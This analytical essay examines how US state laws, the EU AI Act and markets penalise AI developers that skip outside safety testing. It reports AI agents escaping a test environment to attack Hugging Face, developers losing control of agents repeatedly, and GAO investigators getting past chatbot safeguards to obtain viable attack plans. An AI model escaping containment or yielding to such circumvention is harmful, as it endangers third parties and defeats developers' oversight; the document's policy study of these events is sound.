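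In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The dispute was about what OpenAI's framework meant, and a company with a less specific framework would have been harder to accuse.

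### New York's weaker second version

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that early drafts of New York's RAISE Act required third-party audits, but the final law does not. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum fines by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

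Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that New York's original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that bring the law close to California's. A developer that already publishes a framework and a report on each model for California should have little extra to do. However, New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

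New York could still become more demanding than California, because its law creates an office that can write further rules. The office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and large developers will pay for its work. It will enforce some provisions and the state's Attorney General will enforce others, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*. The office might require developers to describe outside tests in more detail than California requires. Requiring the tests themselves would be harder to justify, because the legislature dropped audits from the bill.

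Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The EU's rule on outside evaluators

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce the risks they find. It does not specify who must do the testing. An annex on documentation refers to "internal and/or external adversarial testing", so the Act itself does not rule out doing all of it in-house.

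Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by independent experts (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires companies that sign to have independent evaluators assess their models for "systemic risks", which include biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. The evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the developer must give them adequate access. This can include a view of the model's internal activity and written reasoning, and a version with as few safeguards as possible, which is often much more than outside testers get.

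A company that has signed can go without outside evaluators in two situations:

1. The model is as safe as, or safer than, another model that has already been through the Code's full risk assessment. The developer has to show this partly with benchmark scores.
2. The developer could not find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

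The first exception makes sense for small updates. Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 27 days after version 1.1, and a full outside evaluation of every such release might add little. But outside testing matters most for models that are clearly more capable than their predecessors, and those should not qualify for the exception because they would score higher on the benchmarks that measure dangerous skills.

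The second exception is easier to abuse. A developer could offer low fees, little time or harsh confidentiality terms, then report that nobody suitable applied. The Code limits this by requiring a developer that used no outside evaluators to justify their absence in a report to the Commission's AI Office. The office can compare that explanation with those of other developers, which presumably recruit from the same small group of testers. The public may never see the explanation, whereas California requires developers to publish their reports.

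The Code is voluntary. In a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, its drafters describe it as one way to comply with some of the Act's duties. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act but not for ignoring the Code, so a developer without outside evaluators could try to prove that its internal testing was just as good, though this would be difficult without independent results.

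The Act also lets the Commission demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to test it, if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its revenue. This is the clearest duty to undergo outside testing in any of the three regimes, though it applies only when the Commission asks, and probably after the model is on sale.

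DeepSeek's R1, the clearest case of abstention, probably falls below the computing thresholds in both California and the EU. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each one. Researchers usually estimate six operations per parameter for each token, which gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

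That is about 3% of California's threshold and a third of the EU's. The additional training for R1 is unlikely to have made up the difference. The Commission can designate a model below the EU threshold as posing systemic risk, but California's Attorney General has no such power.

### xAI signed one chapter and Meta signed none

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code in summer 2025. No Chinese developer was among the original signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to AI for Less Suffering's copy of the Commission's page, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

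xAI therefore accepted the chapter that contains the rule on outside evaluators, even though it has reported so little outside testing. Its cards for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.5, both released after it signed, mention no outside safety tester. This does not prove that xAI broke its commitment. Outsiders might have tested the models without xAI telling the public, or the company might have relied on one of the exceptions. The AI Office should be able to find out, because xAI owes it a report on each model that the chapter covers.

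Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The Code's rule on outside evaluators does go beyond the Act, though Kaplan did not single it out. Meta later let an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, test Muse Spark. Meta still has to obey the Act for any model it offers in the EU.

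Before its powers began, the Commission warned that companies that had not signed the Code might receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office would know less about them. Meta's refusal to sign may therefore have made an outside test of its models more likely. This pressure applies to developers that avoid the Code, so Meta could face it even if outsiders tested every one of its models.

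It is unclear whether the Commission has used its powers against xAI or Meta since 2 August 2026, because it can ask a company for documents without announcing the request. Even if it has, a fine would probably take much longer than four months. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first formal case against X in December 2023 and imposed the €120 million fine two years later.

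### How large a fine could be

Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion. The largest fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, so as a share of revenue it comes to

$1 million ÷ $200 billion = 0.0005%.

Meta earns that much in less than three minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $6 billion for Meta, or about 11 days' revenue. The table compares Meta with a developer whose revenue is just above $500 million, the threshold for the fines in California and New York.

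| Regime | Maximum for Meta | Share of Meta's revenue | Share for a developer with revenue just over $500 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.0005% | 0.2% |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.0005% | 0.2% |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 0.0015% | 0.6% |
| EU AI Act | $6 billion | 3% | A little over 3%, because of the €15 million minimum cap |

California could seek a separate fine for each missing report or false statement, but even 100 fines at the $1 million maximum would total only 0.05% of Meta's revenue. California sets each fine according to the severity of the violation, so a first offence may cost much less than the maximum.

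Fines as small as $1 million would not make developers arrange tests, even if the law required testing. For Larkfield AI, with revenue of $2 billion, an outside test would delay a release by two weeks and cost $10 million in sales. If Larkfield were certain to be fined $1 million for skipping the test, it would still save $9 million. The EU's maximum fine for Larkfield is $60 million, so testing would be cheaper if the company saw more than a one in six chance of paying the full amount. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order a developer to withdraw it, which might cost more than the fine.

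Even small fines can get developers to disclose, because publishing a few true sentences costs almost nothing. A large developer is also likely to want to avoid the embarrassment of a state lawsuit. SB 53 will probably get most developers to report whether outsiders tested their models, but give them little reason to have the tests done.

### The first lawsuits rely on older laws

California's biggest case against a frontier developer so far stems from a July 2026 incident in which AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid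 growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes it as part of a wider increase in official inquiries, alongside the Federal Trade Commission's.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored its own policies, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models carelessly, but does not base these allegations on a lack of outside testing before release. An outside test of a finished model would have come too late to prevent an attack by an experimental one.

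The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, by Pho (2026), reported in September that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI attack, and that the law's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, thought passing such a narrow law had been a mistake. The gap comes from SB 53's definitions, under which a loss of control generally counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it kills or injures someone. The main exceptions are harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

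Other parts of SB 53 look more relevant, because Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading statements and of breaking its own policies. He could still use them, since the unfair competition law allows California to sue over violations of other laws. The unfair competition law also has more flexible remedies. A court can order a company to change what it does and impose a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. At that rate, 400 violations would match one maximum fine under SB 53, but courts have sometimes counted every misleading communication with a customer separately. If a court found 1 million violations by OpenAI, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion.

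A few days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (xAI's parent) under the same unfair competition law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups argue that none of the companies can reliably control its models. Anthropic and OpenAI were included alongside xAI despite their records of outside testing. The groups could not have sued for fines under SB 53 because only the Attorney General can.

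### Washington's attempts to override the states

On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but Congress can override one (pre-emption) or a court can strike it down. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a budget bill's ban on enforcing state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress to override state laws that burden AI development. By its own terms, SB 53 stops applying wherever federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

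California was still working out how to implement SB 53 in November 2026, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argued that the state's choices would affect AI governance across the country and abroad. Developers have less reason to fight SB 53 than a law requiring outside testing, because SB 53 requires documents that most of them already publish. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the main loss would be information about outside testing. Developers could again release a model without disclosing whether anyone outside the company had tested it, as xAI did with Grok 4.

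California's proposed Assure Act would place third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, which might cover experiments like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. The auditors would not necessarily test each model before its release, but a developer could no longer comply with the state's rules just by stating truthfully that no outsider had been involved.

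## What the cases share, and what they imply for voluntary testing

Until a law requires outside testing, a developer can weigh the cost of a test against what it might lose by skipping it. Most of the losses so far had causes other than skipped testing. For each main case, the table shows the answers to the three questions that define a penalty for avoiding testing.

| Case | Was missing testing the reason? | Size of the cost | Would testing have removed it? |
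| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government bans on DeepSeek | Mostly no: data reaching China | Small, and use kept growing | No |
| Companies' blocks on DeepSeek's app | No: data again | Larger, but Microsoft still sold access to the models | No |
| Pentagon's refusal of Grok before 2025 | Partly: xAI had done too little red-teaming of its own | One big customer, until July 2025 | Not by itself |
| GSA's delay, and Grok's absence from USAi | No: Grok's behaviour | Small | Only if xAI fixed the faults |
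| Microsoft's delay of Grok 4 | No: bad test results | About two months on one platform | Only if xAI fixed the faults |
| Action abroad over Grok's images | Mostly no: illegal images | Possibly hundreds of millions of dollars | Only if xAI fixed the faults |
| Federal pressure on Meta | Yes, for government testing | No known loss of money | Probably |
| Federal action against Anthropic and OpenAI | No: outsiders had tested both | Billions, by Anthropic's own forecast | No |
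| California and New York laws | No: the offence is failing to disclose | Tiny for a large developer | Not needed |
| EU AI Act | It could be | No known fine | Probably |

Only Meta clearly faced consequences because testing was missing, and the known ones were emails, negotiations and unflattering headlines. xAI lost more over Grok, but its customers and regulators were reacting to faults they had found or feared in the model. External testing for those faults would have helped xAI only if the company had then fixed them.

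### Why the outcomes differed

DeepSeek and xAI both escaped penalties for avoiding external safety testing, for nearly opposite reasons. Governments objected to DeepSeek's ties to China, which no safety test can change, so they had little reason to ask for one. xAI could have met a demand for testing, but US officials wanted its products, including a possible replacement for Claude on classified systems. The US government has far more influence over American developers than over Chinese ones, and it has rarely used that influence to get models tested.

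The effect of a penalty also depends on whether people use a developer's app or run its weights themselves. South Korea's regulator got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app, but no government can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Weights are also a poor target for a financial penalty, because DeepSeek lets companies run its open models without paying it and so loses no sale when a bank deletes its copy.

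Losing access to a market seems to change developers' behaviour faster than the threat of a fine. DeepSeek in South Korea and X in Indonesia and Malaysia made concessions within weeks, and regained access after dealing with a specific complaint or promising to. A government could similarly block a model until an outsider had tested it, but none appears to have done so.

Such a block could also hurt the country that imposed it. After the Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office warned that customers who feared sudden disruptions might keep American models out of critical work and turn to Chinese ones. As evidence, the letter cited a Chinese lab under US trade restrictions whose share price roughly doubled after the order. If that lab was Z.ai, its release of GLM-5.2 four days after the order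 explains the rise at least as well. The worry about reliability is still reasonable, and it would also apply to a ban on untested models if developers could not find out in advance which tests they had to arrange.

### When skipping a test pays

A developer that cares only about money will skip outside testing when

C + D + q × B > p × L

where:

- C is the cost of the test itself, such as staff time, computing and support for the testers.
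- D is the cost of delay, meaning the sales the developer loses while the release waits.
- q is the probability that the testers find something bad, and B is what that finding would cost the developer in repairs, further delay and bad publicity.
- p is the extra probability of a penalty because the developer skipped the test, and L is the size of that penalty.

The definition of p includes only extra risk. Anthropic ran a serious risk of losing government business whether or not anyone tested its models, so that risk does not count towards p.

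SpaceX, which owns xAI, publishes figures that help estimate D but are easy to misuse. Its AI segment had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*), or about $82 million a day. If two weeks of testing cost xAI all of that revenue, the delay would cost $1.15 billion, and hardly any realistic penalty for avoiding testing would be large enough to justify the delay.

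But most of the segment's revenue does not depend on when a new Grok model comes out. It includes payments from Anthropic and Google for leased computing capacity, which would continue if the next Grok were two weeks late, as well as revenue from the social network X. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports $7.02 billion from "solutions and infrastructure" and $538 million from advertising, and lists the purchase of the coding tool Cursor among the causes of growth.

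The second quarter gives a better estimate of Grok's revenue. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported AI revenue of $2.56 billion, of which $1.6 billion came from newly signed cloud agreements, leaving $960 million. If advertising brought in about as much as it did in the third quarter, roughly $420 million remains for Grok and everything else, or just under $5 million a day.

The table below rounds this to $5 million and assumes that a delay costs xAI 10% of those sales, since most customers would keep paying for the existing model. The $200 million penalty is the maximum value of xAI's Pentagon award. The other numbers are assumptions chosen to illustrate the method.

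| Term | Assumption | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C, the test | $2 million | $2 million |
| D, the delay | 14 days × $5 million × 10% | $7 million |
| q × B, a bad finding | 20% × $50 million | $10 million |
| Total cost of testing | | $19 million |
| p × L, the expected penalty | 2% × $200 million | $4 million |

With these numbers, xAI saves $15 million by skipping the test. The next table changes one term at a time and keeps the others fixed.

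| Term changed | Range | Total cost of testing | Expected penalty | Does testing pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the test | $0.5 million to $10 million | $17.5 million to $27 million | $4 million | No |
| Length of the delay | 0 to 42 days | $12 million to $33 million | $4 million | No |
| Probability of a bad finding | 0 to 100% | $9 million to $59 million | $4 million | No |
| Size of the penalty | $1 million to $560 million | $19 million | $0.02 million to $11 million | No |
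| Probability of the penalty | 0 to 100% | $19 million | $0 to $200 million | Yes, above 9.5% |

The decision to test depends most on the probability of a penalty. If xAI saw only a 2% chance of paying, even a $560 million penalty, about 3% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, would not persuade it to test. At that probability, the penalty would have to exceed $950 million. Anthropic's forecast of its losses shows that the government can impose a cost of that size, but the government's reasons in that case were unrelated to testing. Making testing quicker and cheaper would help but would not be enough on its own, because in this example the expected cost of a bad finding alone exceeds the expected penalty.

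A bad finding can also save a developer money if the developer acts on it. If a test gave xAI a 20% chance of avoiding $100 million in losses from lawsuits like those over Grok's images, it would be worth $20 million, enough to justify its whole cost even without a penalty for skipping it. This may partly explain why some developers arrange tests that nobody requires.

Findings that reach the government are riskier. On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that an AI tool, apparently Anthropic's, had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, according to the Seattle television station KIRO 7. Warner attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency. The Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic the next day. The department's stated concern was jailbreaks, so the timing may be a coincidence, but another developer could easily conclude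 that B is very large when the testers work for the government.

### Why buyers rarely treat silence as bad news

Customers could make a penalty more likely, without any new law, by assuming the worst about developers that publish no outside tests. A well-known result in economics implies that they should. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that sellers who know the quality of their products, and can prove it, will end up revealing it, a process economists call "unravelling".

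Suppose five developers have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each can publish its score but can't lie about it. If nobody publishes, buyers treat every model as a 3, the average. The developers with a 4 and a 5 lose from this, so they publish. Buyers then know that the silent developers score 1, 2 or 3, and treat them as a 2. The developer with a 3 now gains by publishing, so it does too. The silent group's average falls to 1.5, so the developer with a 2 publishes as well. Only the developer with a 1 stays silent, and buyers correctly infer its score.

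Each step depends on buyers noticing who is silent and drawing the right conclusion. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a game much like the example above. One player saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and the other player then guessed it. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate.

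Players revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. Many guessers were too trusting when they heard nothing, unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. The players who withheld numbers had accurate beliefs, on average, about how guessers would respond, so staying silent made sense.

Buyers of AI models know less than the players who had to guess. The players knew that a number existed and that someone was withholding it. A bank that sees no outside test in a system card can't tell whether the test went badly, the developer never arranged one, or the government has the results and won't publish them. CAISI's halt in publishing and the White House's request about British testers give developers innocent reasons for silence, which benefit careless developers as much as careful ones.

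Buyers get little feedback either. A company that chooses an untested model seldom learns whether a test would have found a problem, especially if the harm falls on someone else.

The theory also assumes that publishing costs nothing and that sellers already know their own quality. A developer that has never had an outside test doesn't know how it would do, and finding out costs $19 million in the example above. If informing customers would add only $10 million in sales, even a developer that expects a good result will publish nothing.

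California's SB 53 removes some of the ambiguity by requiring large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved, so buyers no longer have to notice an omission themselves. A buyer such as a bank still needs someone to read the report and take the answer into account.

### Voluntary programmes without sanctions

The chemical industry tried something similar to voluntary AI testing after a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The main American trade association started a programme called Responsible Care, whose members promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents and community relations. In the programme's early years, the association did not require outsiders to check on members or punish those that failed to follow the codes.

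*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for differences between their businesses. It found no sign that the programme made members improve faster. Members improved more slowly than other chemical companies, which fits the explanation that some joined for the reputation and then did little to improve.

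Companies chose whether to join the programme, so King and Lenox could not run a controlled experiment. Those that joined may have expected trouble cutting their emissions. But the study had good data, because federal law made factories report their toxic releases whether or not they belonged to the programme. AI has no equivalent reporting requirement, so a researcher repeating the study on the White House accord would have to rely mostly on what the companies and their auditors chose to publish.

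The best available study of AI companies has this problem. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including one to have their models red-teamed both internally and externally. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored each item separately, agreed 76% of the time, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

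The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues give the average for this as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the individual scores they describe fit 17%.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which the researchers attributed to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point on the indicator for sharing information with the government, based on their agreements to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The market apparently rewarded companies for publicising their models' abilities, but gave most of them too little reason to let officials examine the risks.

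A score of zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so some companies may have done more than they disclosed. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because OpenAI and Anthropic might have signed those agreements anyway. The situation has improved since 2024, as Google, Microsoft and xAI now have agreements with CAISI.

The September 2026 accord fixes one weakness of both programmes by requiring an outside auditor, but it still states no penalty for a company that breaks its promise.

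### The objection that tested models fail too

Developers that avoid outside testing could argue that they deserve no penalty because tested models are not safe either. The strongest evidence for this view comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. In spring 2026 its staff posed as malicious users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, without telling the companies. All four chatbots gave them information that could help someone carry out an attack, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November.

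ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, a homemade bomb or an attack on the electrical grid, and tested each chatbot once. At first, each chatbot refused requests, removed information or suspended the account. GAO's staff got past these safeguards with common techniques and had a plan from each chatbot within 12 hours. Experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad, then confirmed that the plans were workable.

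Three of the four developers have reported a good deal of outside testing, and xAI has disclosed much less. Yet GAO got viable terror plans from all four companies' chatbots. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes GAO's Kevin Walsh as saying the products were "not fully in the control of the companies". If a chatbot is still open to common tricks after months of work with outside testers, customers might reasonably ask why they should pay more for a tested one.

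GAO's method can't answer that question, because GAO tested each chatbot only once and did not disclose which result came from which company. A chatbot that resisted 40% of such attempts would still fail a single test 60% of the time. Four chatbots that each resisted 20% of attempts would all fail in 41% of exercises like this one. The tests show that a determined person can get dangerous help from any of the four, but not how much the difficulty varies among them. Anthropic also objected to GAO's comparison of the models.

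Other tests have found large differences between chatbots. In late 2025, researchers posed as users planning shootings, assassinations and bombings, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. On average, the chatbots gave usable help about 75% of the time. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of cases, while Meta AI helped in 97% of responses. CAISI's 2025 jailbreak tests had found a similar gap between DeepSeek's models and American ones.

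These figures show that some models are safer than others, but they don't prove that outside testing made them safer. ChatGPT and Gemini also gave harmful answers in the study that Engadget described, although outsiders had tested their developers' models. Anthropic may simply put more effort into refusals.

A better reply is that outside testing is useful partly because it finds failures. GAO's exercise was an outside test, and all four companies told GAO they had since improved their products. If someone had run the same exercise before release, the companies could have made some of those improvements before the public had the models. Testing a model without its safeguards, which GAO did not attempt, also helps a developer decide how strong the safeguards need to be, even if someone later gets around them.

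The objection would also give developers a bad incentive. If customers punish a company when a test finds a fault but ignore companies that were never tested, the safest choice is to avoid tests. A penalty for skipping them corrects this only if it is larger than the penalty for an honest bad result.

### Ways to raise the penalty

The federal government could make outside testing a condition of buying a frontier model. Agencies must already get a model card or similar document from vendors, so they could ask for an outside tester's report as well. A developer that skipped the test would then almost certainly lose any federal business it wanted. In the example above, p would rise from 2% to nearly 100%, and the value of a $200 million contract would easily exceed the $19 million cost of the test.

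However, testing every release would cost more than the contract is worth. xAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026 and Grok 4.6 in August, and at one model a month, testing would cost $228 million a year. The government could solve this by requiring a full test only for models that are clearly more capable than those already tested, much as the EU's Code of Practice does.

Capacity would be a bigger problem. CAISI is small, and a queue for its tests would delay every developer further. Private testers could do some of the work, but a firm that depends on developers' fees has a reason to test them leniently.

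A purchasing rule also gives officials a new way to favour or punish companies. The White House's intervention for Grok and the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic make it easy to imagine officials waiving the rule for a supplier they want and delaying the tests of one they dislike. The rule also wouldn't affect DeepSeek, which already can't sell to the government, and would have little effect on Meta, which barely needs government sales.

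An industry body could move the decision further from politicians. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine them or bar them from the business. Most firms that trade shares for the public have to belong. A similar body for AI could hire specialists at industry salaries, update its tests quickly, and charge developers for the cost.

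FINRA differs from Responsible Care mainly in its powers. Brokers can't simply leave, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA. An AI body without a law behind it would have neither advantage, and King and Lenox's results suggest that it would achieve little. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so losing one firm's fees barely affects its budget. If six AI developers funded a similar body, each would supply a large part of its budget and could threaten to leave. The largest companies might also write rules that suited them and burdened smaller rivals.

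Legislation could supply the missing powers. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, a witness named Ramzanali said the risks were "not commensurate with a self-certification voluntary regime", and that no other field answers grave dangers with paperwork. He overstated the contrast, because American carmakers also certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. But the government can buy the cars, test them and order a recall, which gives carmakers a strong reason to be honest. Congress has given no US agency a comparable power designed for AI models.

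Senator Warner tried to move an AI safety bill through the Senate in autumn 2026, but a Republican objection blocked it. He promised to keep pushing (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Talks on a bipartisan bill had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, which improves Warner's chances. A bill would still normally need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who thinks AI companies should police themselves.

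The draft's substance is also open to objection. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators in the bipartisan talks wanted a power to block unsafe models. Blocking a model would be a far larger penalty than any fine in California or New York. But this power wouldn't necessarily cover untested models, and unless the law tied the two together, a developer might fear that a test would give the government the evidence it needed for a ban. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. If it removed SB 53's disclosure rule without adding a testing requirement, the public could know less than it does now about who tests models.

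The same draft included a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. Under a liability rule like this one, people who suffer harm can sue the developer. One advantage is that Congress would not have to specify the tests. Once most large developers used outside testers, a court could treat a company that did not as careless, and the standard could rise as testing improved.

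Liability is weakest for the rare disasters that a lot of outside testing is meant to prevent. Suppose a release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and an outside test would halve that chance. The test would save the developer $5 million in expected damages, far less than the $19 million it costs. A smaller company would go bankrupt long before paying $10 billion, so it has even less reason to worry. Victims might also struggle to prove that a model caused the harm, especially if the attacker ran a modified copy of open weights.

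Victims could also use a developer's test results against it in court, as the FTC might. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting the damages a company owes if qualified outsiders tested its model and it fixed the serious problems they found. But if any outside test qualified, developers would choose the easiest one, and victims of a badly tested model would find it harder to win compensation than they do today.
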